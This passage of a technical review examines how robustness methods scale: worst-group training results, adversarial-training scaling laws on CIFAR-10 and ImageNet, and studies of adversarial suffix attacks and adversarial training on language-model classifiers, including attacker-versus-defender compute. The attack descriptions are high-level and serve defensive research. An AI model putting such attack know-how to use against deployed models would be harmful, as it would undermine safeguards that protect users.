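Zang and colleagues prove that the average regret per step tends to zero, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a language model is not convex. Their experiments avoid repeated passes over the data, so the interpolation argument is no reason to expect the choice of source to lose its effect.

On preference data, a 3B Qwen model scored 76.8% on its worst source with uniform sampling and 79.3% with DUCB, averaged over three training runs. DUCB scored higher in all three, by 2.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 1.0. No other comparison was repeated. A competing method that first trains a specialist model for each source reached 80.3%. On a 3B Llama model, a simple set of fixed weights scored 80.2% and DUCB only 77.4%, although the same kind of fixed weights did worse than uniform sampling on the Qwen model. DUCB's main advantage is that it needs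 neither specialist models nor weights chosen in advance.

### Post-training gains at different sizes

Panaganti et al. and Zang et al. both tested several model sizes. The table shows the share of problems that Panaganti et al.'s models solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | More weight on high-loss groups | Varying number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
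| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Panaganti and colleagues describe these gains as 9% to 13%, which are relative increases. In points, weighting gained 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 from the smallest to the largest model. It removed 10%, 17% and 15% of the failures, and varying the number of answers removed 11%, 14% and 15%. Measured by the share of failures removed, the benefit does not shrink with model size.

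The trend differs between benchmarks, however. On MATH-500, the gain in average accuracy over the eight attempts from weighting fell from 12.6 points to 3.7 and then 2.7, and the share of errors removed fell from 25% to 10%. On a set of olympiad problems, the gains were 2.0, 10.5 and 5.5 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each run, which can favor a method whose accuracy fluctuates more.

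Zang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst source, which is closer to what worst-group training is meant to improve.

| Type of training | Model | Uniform sampling | DUCB | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.85% | 24.02% | 1.17 |
| Example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15% | 28.52% | 1.37 |
| Example answers | Llama3.1-8B | 22.07% | 24.22% | 2.15 |
| GRPO, logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.73% | 16.53% | 1.80 |
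| GRPO, logic puzzles | Llama3.2-1B | 10.79% | 15.40% | 4.61 |
| GRPO, logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89% | 21.81% | 2.92 |
| GRPO, common-sense questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.38% | 69.77% | 4.39 |
| GRPO, common-sense questions | Llama3.2-3B | 69.23% | 74.41% | 5.18 |
| GRPO, common-sense questions | Qwen3-8B | 81.40% | 81.40% | 0 |
| GRPO, common-sense questions | GLM4-9B | 77.91% | 84.88% | 6.97 |

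Zang and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that the gains in reinforcement learning are clearer on smaller models. They suggest that larger models may already know enough to cope with uneven data. But on the common-sense questions, the gain was zero for an 8B model and largest for the 9B one. Only two pairs of models share a family and a task, Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B and Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 1.5B, and in both the larger model gained slightly more.

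Most of these differences are too small to be conclusive. Scores of 77.91% and 84.88% correspond to 67 and 73 right answers out of 86, so the largest gain in the table probably amounts to six questions. The gains from training on example answers amount to 6 to 11 questions out of 512. They also came with a drop in average accuracy over the sources for all three models, of 2.8 points on the 3B model, 1.5 on the 7B and 0.7 on the 8B. A convincing test would need repeated runs, larger test sets and models far larger than 9B, the largest size in these experiments.

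## Adversarial training across compute budgets

The evidence on adversarial training is better than the evidence from the worst-group experiments. Researchers have run adversarial training hundreds of times with different amounts of compute and fitted curves to the results, first for small images and later for language models. The worst-group experiments covered at most four sizes of any one kind of model, and many of the differences between sizes were too small to be conclusive.

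### The min-max objective

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the data distribution, $\delta$ is the change to the input $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so a color value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and its repeated steps make the method computationally intensive.

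Such small changes matter because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each one a weight of magnitude about 0.01. Moving every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. The classifier then mislabels an image that it had labeled correctly with a margin of 0.9, although no number changed by more than about 3% of its range.

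The objective is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which in general minimizes the worst average loss over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that the model might face:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

In Group DRO, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of the listed groups. In adversarial training, it contains every distribution that results from moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and keeping its label. Since each input can move independently, the worst distribution moves each one to the point within $\epsilon$ where its loss is highest, and the objective becomes the average of these maximum losses.

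Adversarial training and group DRO therefore protect against different things. Adversarial training still averages the loss over examples, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land, out of 4,795, get as little weight as they do under ERM. Group DRO doesn't protect against small alterations to the images. Neither method protects against a shift to a new hospital whose stains change the colors by more than $\epsilon$.

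### Compute and robustness on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. They varied the network from 36 to 266 million parameters and the attack from 1 to 10 steps. They also varied the loss, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. To measure robustness they used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, because a model can resist the attack it trained on and still fail against a stronger one. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust model in each, and fitted

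$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy under attack by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 66% would take about 14,000 times the compute. That last figure is very rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would make it about 600 times.

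Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute improves adversarial training less than standard training. Their evidence for standard training comes from earlier work rather than matched runs of their own, and an exponent for accuracy is a poor basis for the comparison. A standard classifier that went from 95% to 97% with ten times the compute would also have an exponent of about 0.01, while making 40% fewer errors. But going from 60% to 61.4% removes only 3.5% of the errors, so accuracy under attack still improved slowly in these experiments.

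Progress may have been slow partly because of the setup. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, when the best published result was already 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also repeated one published recipe and got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, a gap they could not explain. Most importantly, no network trained on more than a million synthetic images, so larger budgets mostly went to larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same data. They note that compute was used more effectively when extra data were available.

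Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, increased the data along with the network. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, with few exceptions using each image only once. The images came from seven generators of different quality. The usual measure of that quality is the Fréchet inception distance $F$, which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. For $N$ parameters and $D$ images, their law is

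$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta},$$

where $L$ combines the loss on attacked and unaltered images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which only better images can lower. For one of the best generators, with $F = 1.76$, the third term is 0.56. With perfect synthetic images it would be 0.48.

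The law also says how to divide a budget. Training takes about $7{,}822ND$ FLOPs, compared with $6ND$ for a language model. Part of the difference is the ten-step attack, which by their count makes each training step nine times as expensive. The rest arises because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when adding 1% to the network helps as much as adding 1% to the data, which gives

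$$N \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With good synthetic images, the exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so ten times the compute should go into a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. This is close to the usual rule for ordinary language models. With poor images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, though these came from a different fitting method. They favor a larger network because adding more poor images helps less.

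By this standard, the previous record-holding network was too large for its training set. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Their largest run used 500 million images and scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Better allocation of compute and more data raised robustness, but only by three points over the previous record.

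### The predicted ceiling

The same law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, thousands of times the compute of the record run, the predicted loss with good synthetic images is still 0.61, of which 0.56 is irreducible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, which is more than a million times the compute of the 70B language model in the earlier example.

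To check whether people also fail on some of these images, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. In 727 of the images, the correct object was no longer clearly visible, and sometimes the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

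This suggests that part of the ceiling comes from the test, which keeps the original label even when the attack has changed what the picture shows. The close match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is an extrapolation far beyond the largest run and the other depends on three people who knew the project and on images made to fool one particular network. Wherever the exact ceiling is, at the rates in the fitted law no plausible compute budget would bring this method close to human accuracy on CIFAR-10.

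### Web-scale image data

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the networks trained on them are small by present standards. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The largest earlier adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters.

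Because web images have captions instead of class labels, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP-style model with a pretrained, frozen text network. The attack alters each image to move its embedding away from its caption's embedding, and the image network is trained to keep the two close.

Most of the compute savings came from dividing training into two stages. The first, much longer stage uses small images and a single attack step, and the second uses full-sized images and three steps. According to the paper, each image takes about eight times as much compute in the second stage as in the first. The default ImageNet schedule has 200 first-stage passes and 20 second-stage passes, which together take as much compute as 45 second-stage passes. Running all 220 passes at the second-stage settings would take about five times as much.

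On a smaller network, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered accuracy under attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps there instead of one doubled the stage's compute and left accuracy under attack at 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%. Strong attacks thus seem to be necessary only at the end of training. If so, the method requires far less compute for large models than the standard multiplier implies.

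The billion-parameter model reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record, whereas the gain on CIFAR-10 was three points. Adversarial training therefore still works with a billion parameters, but it is unclear how much of the ImageNet gain came from size, because the data and the training recipe also changed. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable, because the ImageNet test allows smaller changes to each pixel (at most 4/255).

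### The record in 2026

Progress on CIFAR-10 has since slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench, the main leaderboard for this problem. *VanillaBench* (2026), from July, counts 98 models in the same category, none of them published after 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) modestly raises the AutoAttack accuracy of leading models by simplifying their internal features after training, and its researchers also applied it to the record network. Because this step supplements adversarial training and uses almost no compute by comparison, it provides little evidence about what a larger training budget would achieve.

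In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, half a percentage point above the web-scale model. They used synthetic images and larger models, and had to counter loss oscillations that led the model to overfit to the attack. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training to both the pre-training and instruction tuning of models that handle images and text.

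### Language models at many sizes

For language models, the broadest study is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). It used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit a comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same text.

They fine-tuned the models as classifiers on six tasks: detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two answers, choosing the less harmful of two answers, and two simple comparisons of words or strings. The attacks add a short string of tokens to the input to change the model's answer. The attack success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it. Inputs that the model already got wrong are excluded so that its ordinary errors aren't counted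 as a lack of robustness.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on one of the comparison tasks, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size in Qwen2.5 models depended on the type of attack.

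Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

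Larger models needed fewer rounds, and thus fewer attacked examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each example takes more compute to construct and train on in a larger model, and the total compute was higher. Larger models that began with an advantage kept but did not extend it, so adversarial training helped small and large models about equally.

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that search for relevant documents. Their robustness to attacks had no clear relation to model size under ordinary training, but after adversarial training it improved smoothly with both model size and the amount of data.

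### Attack compute against defense compute

Because attackers and defenders can both increase their compute, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. When they plotted attack compute against adversarial training compute on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defense compute would raise the attacker's requirement by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more than 2% of the time.

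For a fixed model, attackers gain when both sides increase their compute equally. They gained even more when the attack differed from the one used in training. But larger models also took more compute to attack, and the balance shifted toward the defender as model size increased. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

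That is a projection from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that developers keep training larger models adversarially. It also depends on how much compute each side uses in practice. A developer trains a model once and then uses it for millions of inputs, while an attacker may need only one success. However, the attack that Howe and colleagues used to generate training examples is inefficient, and they expect that methods that alter the model's internal representations could reduce the compute needed for defense.

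Nearly all this evidence concerns classifiers. In the one test on generated text, larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Because those models had already undergone safety training, the result fits the finding that larger models learn more from each safety example but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### How the cost of a fixed target grows

Howe and colleagues published their data, and Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used them to answer a more specific question: how much compute does it take to bring the attack success rate down to 10%? The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method before looking at the results. A run counted as successful only if it stayed at the target at the next measurement and kept its ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. The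 cost $B$ follows

$$B(N) = a\,N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. For a model ten times as large, the cost is $10^{0.60} \approx 4.0$ times as high, or between 2.6 and 6.0 times over the interval. Pre-training a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times the compute, since all sizes train on the same amount of text. The defense therefore becomes relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3% of pre-training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

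This fits the finding that larger models need fewer examples but more compute. In Canale's results, the number of training examples needed falls with model size as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times as large needs about 38% as many. Each example takes ten times the compute, so total compute rises by a factor of about $0.38 \times 10 = 3.8$, close to the measured factor of 4.0.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost for a model ten times as large |
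|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

The exponents may be too low because Howe and colleagues did not train all model sizes the same way. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore trained longer against weak attacks, which probably made their defense appear to need more compute than it does. The four smallest models were trained the same way and had an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

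The compute needed for adversarial training may also grow faster at larger model sizes, though this result could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). If the exponent rose above 1, the defense would take a growing share of the compute budget. This is a single-author preprint about small classifiers, with two training runs per size on the main task. Kimi K2 has nearly 400 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The preprint still gives the most direct estimate of how the compute needed for adversarial training grows with a language model's size, and it does not support the idea that this compute becomes prohibitive.

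### Transfer to other attacks

A model can learn to handle the attack used in training without becoming robust in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an extreme case from adversarial training on ImageNet, in which models became more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The attack computed each alteration using the correct label, and the models had learned to infer the label from the alteration.

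Robustness carries over to attacks that resemble the one used in training. The web-scale model was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It also beat the previous best among models trained this way by about 14 and 13 points on two attacks that instead limit the total change to the image. Howe and colleagues found that training against a strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker one.

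The reverse was much less successful. Training on random strings lowered the strong attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helped larger ones less. In Canale's analysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target against the strong attack, and the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. A training attack that uses less compute may therefore never give the required protection.

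Howe and colleagues also moved the added string away from the end of the input, where it had been in training. When it was slightly before the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the very beginning, no model, large or small, was reliably protected.

### Transfer to natural shifts

The min-max objective gives little reason to expect protection against natural shifts. It covers changes of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel, and a photograph taken at night or a drawing of the same object differs by much more than that. Adversarial training could help only indirectly, by leading the network to rely on features that stay predictive under those shifts. This is possible, since Debenedetti and colleagues cite work that connects robustness to small perturbations with better features and better generalization.

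The evidence that adversarial training helps under natural distribution shift is mostly unfavorable. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness only on shifts between video frames, where the adversarially trained networks were still less accurate than ordinary ones, and the two adversarial fine-tuning methods in the question-answering comparison brought no noticeable improvement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studies extra computation at test time as another defense, also notes that adversarial training can harm performance on unattacked data. The record adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary networks, so its accuracy would have to fall about six points less than theirs under a natural shift just to match them.

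Ordinary scaling may improve robustness more than adversarial training does. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models on random noise, masked images, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. The average failure rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The paper describes all of these alterations as attacks, but most are closer to synthetic or natural shifts because they were not optimized against the model. Larger models also tend to be trained on more and better data, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size.

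Most of the negative results for adversarial training come from networks much smaller than the billion-parameter one. A fair test at that size would train a second network without adversarial training, using the same web images and total compute, and compare the two on sketches, renditions and newly collected photographs. If the adversarially trained network did worse on these images, its 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack would still matter to someone expecting attacks, but not to a developer concerned with images from a new hospital or camera.

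## Whether small models and existing test sets can predict robustness at scale

Developers rarely train a very large model twice to measure how much a robustness method helps, so researchers test the methods on small models, often with test sets that are several years old. A small model may respond to a method differently from a large one, and an old test set may no longer contain a real distribution shift.

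König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat both problems as questions about cause and effect. They write $\psi$ for the training recipe, which covers everything the developer controls, such as the architecture and the data. A treatment $a$ changes the recipe, and $y$ is the outcome of interest. The effect of the treatment is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi],$$

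where $y(\varnothing)$ is the outcome of the unchanged recipe. For example, $a$ could be Group DRO, $\psi$ the recipe of a trillion-parameter model, and $y$ its accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

An experiment has statistical validity if it includes enough runs to rule out chance, and internal validity if its design shows what caused the difference. Small models make both easier to achieve, because researchers can train many of them and change one thing at a time. An experiment also needs construct validity, meaning that its treatment and outcome are the ones the question is about, and external validity, meaning that its result also holds for the training recipe that matters. Small models are weakest on external validity. As König and colleagues stress, small experiments alone cannot establish it, so researchers also have to train a larger model and check whether the result holds.

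Studies of public models, by contrast, can include large models, but those models differ in many ways at once. For example, newer models have both newer architectures and training data closer to the benchmark tasks, so it is hard to tell which improved their scores.

Experiments can also mislead when they replace the training being studied with a version that takes less compute. König and colleagues give the example of privacy research, where many experiments fine-tune a model for several epochs to learn what it would memorize in single-pass pre-training. This overestimates the leakage, because models usually forget examples from early in pre-training. For reweighting, the same substitution would probably underestimate the effect. In theory, example weights lose their effect over many epochs but keep it in a single pass, so a failure of Group DRO after long fine-tuning is only weak evidence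 that it would fail in pre-training.

### Choices that changed with scale

The best evidence on external validity comes from research on choosing training data, where developers routinely rely on small models. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best mixture of sources depends on the length of training, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and text from seven sources. The researchers used their method to search for the best mixture for 0.3 billion tokens and for 1.2 billion, then trained a model on each mixture at both lengths. RegMix is an earlier method for the same task. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

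| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| New method, tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| New method, tuned at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of the new method's mixtures won at the length it was tuned for, but only by 0.18 and 0.12, which could be due to chance. The mixture from the short run still achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain in the long one. The risk of relying on a short run is clearer with RegMix. Its advantage over equal shares fell from 3.1% of perplexity in the short run to 0.9% in the long one, so a developer who had tested it only in the short run would have expected more than three times the actual benefit.

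Kang and colleagues explain the change with a formula in which $N_i$ tokens from source $i$ leave a loss of $\beta_i N_i^{-\gamma_i}$. Minimizing the total loss for a fixed number of tokens gives

$$N_i = \left(\frac{\beta_i \gamma_i}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\gamma_i)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all sources and falls as the budget grows. A source with a large $\gamma_i$ is quickly exhausted, so its share shrinks. Suppose an encyclopedia has $\gamma = 1$ and a collection of web pages has $\gamma = 1/3$, and the best small mixture has 6 billion tokens from the encyclopedia and 3 billion from the web (all invented). When $\lambda$ falls to a sixteenth, the encyclopedia's tokens increase fourfold and the web's eightfold, to 24 billion each. Another such step gives 96 and 192 billion. The encyclopedia's share has gone from two thirds to one third.

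Since each step multiplies a source's tokens by a constant factor, two small budgets are enough to extrapolate to a larger one. At 3 billion tokens, the extrapolated mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for DoReMi's. DoReMi's mixture did better on five of the seven sources, but on the source with the highest perplexity it had 39.4, compared with 34.2 for the extrapolated mixture. This last result is the closest to worst-group performance, but the comparison is not quite fair to DoReMi, which tries to reduce the highest excess loss over a reference model, not the highest loss.

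In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that the better dataset for a short training run can be the worse one for a longer run. They trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned web images, either unfiltered or reduced to the 10% whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool produced the better model. At that point, a model trained on the filtered set had used each image about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the whole pool.

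They assume that an example's usefulness halves after a certain number of repetitions. Suppose filtered images start out twice as useful as unfiltered ones, and any image loses half its usefulness every ten passes (these numbers are also invented). After 11 passes over the filtered images, their usefulness has fallen from 2 to 0.93. The unfiltered pool is ten times as large, so the same amount of training covers it only 1.1 times, and its usefulness falls from 1 to 0.93. Further training is then more useful on the unfiltered images.

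The reversal therefore depends on how long the model trains relative to the supply of good data. A developer with enough filtered images for a single pass would not see it. Among robustness methods, the closest parallel is discarding majority examples to balance the groups, which worked well for Sagawa and colleagues when they kept 3.4% of CelebA. In a much longer run, the model would repeat that small subset many times, and the advantage over using all the data might disappear. Goyal and colleagues did not test this case.

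The ranking can also depend on settings other than model size, such as the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 training sets that differed in their sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. They trained more than 20,000 models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the larger ones separately for each training set. When the small models used the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). When the small models used learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92.

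Even at a single size, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and a version of it with more duplicates removed. Wang and colleagues explain such reversals with a single training step at learning rate $\eta$, which changes the validation loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, G + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 C.$$

$G$ measures how well the gradient on the training set aligns with the gradient on the validation data, and $C$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves in that direction. Suppose one dataset has $G = 1$ and $C = 10$, and another has $G = 0.8$ and $C = 2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0095 and the second by 0.0079. At 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.05 and the second by 0.07, so the order reverses. At a very low learning rate, the $C$ term is negligible, and the remaining $G$ term seems to rank datasets similarly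 at all model sizes.

This remedy may not work for robustness methods. A very low learning rate keeps a model far from fitting its data perfectly, and example weights have the most effect on such models. In fine-tuning over many epochs, reweighting would probably help a small model trained this way more than it helped a large, fully trained one.

### Results that carried over

Other results have transferred over large differences in scale. König and colleagues note that DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. *Predictable Scale* (2025) warns that findings from affordable experiments often fail at production scale, but it offers a formula, based on about 1,000 trained models, for predicting the loss of large models from small ones.

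Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets and measured their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, put the training sets in mostly the same order as the losses of the 760M models. When the small models used 370 times less compute, their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models on four tests, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. Small models could be informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing, because their losses still varied with the training data.

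How small a model can be depends on its purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues used small image classifiers to estimate how much each training image affects a large classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the estimates became much worse only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller than the large one. On ImageNet, a thousandfold reduction lowered the estimates' correlation with actual results from 0.21 to 0.19, but 0.21 is already low. When they used small language models to select training data for a 760M model, the benefit began to drop when the small models used a quarter of the large model's compute.

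DataDecide (2025), a collection of models with up to 1 billion parameters from the research institute AI2, can also be used to test whether small models can help choose training data. Wang and colleagues object that its models use the same training configuration for every dataset, so conclusions from them may not hold for models tuned to each dataset.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Khaddaj and colleagues used ten training sets, including whole sources such as Wikipedia, which differ so much that their ranking is probably easy to reproduce. Wang and colleagues used 23 training sets, several of which were close variants of one another. Most robustness methods gain at most a few points over well-tuned ERM, so comparing them is more like comparing close variants.

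These experiments all test choices of data, and most measure average loss. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that narrower measures can change direction as models grow, and worst-group accuracy is a narrow measure. In DoReMi's experiments, a data mixture found with a 280M model still helped an 8B model, but training with Group DRO, which helped smaller models, already hurt at 510M. So even if data choices transfer to larger models, the method used to find them may not.

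*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) comes closer to predicting the effect of a method. It uses about 100 public models to predict how much language models will gain, as they improve, from step-by-step reasoning or from taking the most common of several answers. Researchers can test either technique by comparing the same finished model with and without it, so the many differences between public models don't confound the comparison. They could study test-time adaptation in the same way, but not a method that has to act during pre-training.

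### What a test of a robustness method would need

A convincing test would use several sizes of one model family. Researchers would predict the method's gain at the largest size from its gains at smaller sizes, then train the largest model with and without the method to check the prediction. Without that check, they would not know whether the curve they fitted to the smaller models extrapolates.

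The test would also need many repeated runs, because a change in a gain is much harder to measure than the gain itself. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A gain of 2 points is then twice its standard error after two runs with the method and two without it. To show with the same confidence that a gain has fallen from 3 points on a small model to 2 on a large one, researchers would need 16 runs with the method and 16 without it at each model size, or 64 in total. If the standard deviation is 5 points, which is close to the variation on the WILDS tumor patches, they would need 1,600 runs.

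If researchers don't tune the method and ERM separately at each model size, a gain may shrink as models grow only because the settings suited the small model. For example, in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5B model to choose how much data their simpler baselines should keep, then reused those amounts on the other models. This keeps the comparison consistent, but the best amounts for the other models may be different.

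Tuning below the largest size takes a manageable amount of compute. If each size takes ten times the compute of the one before, 20 runs at the second-largest size take as much compute as two at the largest. Repeating runs at the largest size takes the most compute, so researchers may be able to detect only big changes there.

### When training data include the test's style

The test data also have to differ from the training data, which is hard to ensure when models are trained on web-scale data. ImageNet-Sketch was a good test for models trained on ImageNet, because only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are drawings, paintings or other renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated this share for LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images. After near-duplicates were removed, renditions made up between 8% and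 14% of the remaining 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on those images has therefore been trained on millions of renditions before it is tested on sketches.

Earlier researchers had removed images that closely resembled the test images, and found that CLIP still did well. But about 11 million other renditions remained in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore set out to remove all renditions. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only the images classified as photographs, at a threshold that gave 98% precision. This left 57 million photographs, on which they trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on these cleaned tests for models trained on 57 million images each.

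| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Training on the "photographs only" set instead of the random sample gave less than half the accuracy on renditions and slightly higher accuracy on photographs. These first two rows alone do not show that renditions made the difference, because the random sample also contains many images of unclear style, such as collages. The third row provides that evidence, since replacing photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions. The 17.8% may still overstate accuracy without renditions in training, because at 98% precision the "photographs only" set could include about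 a million other images.

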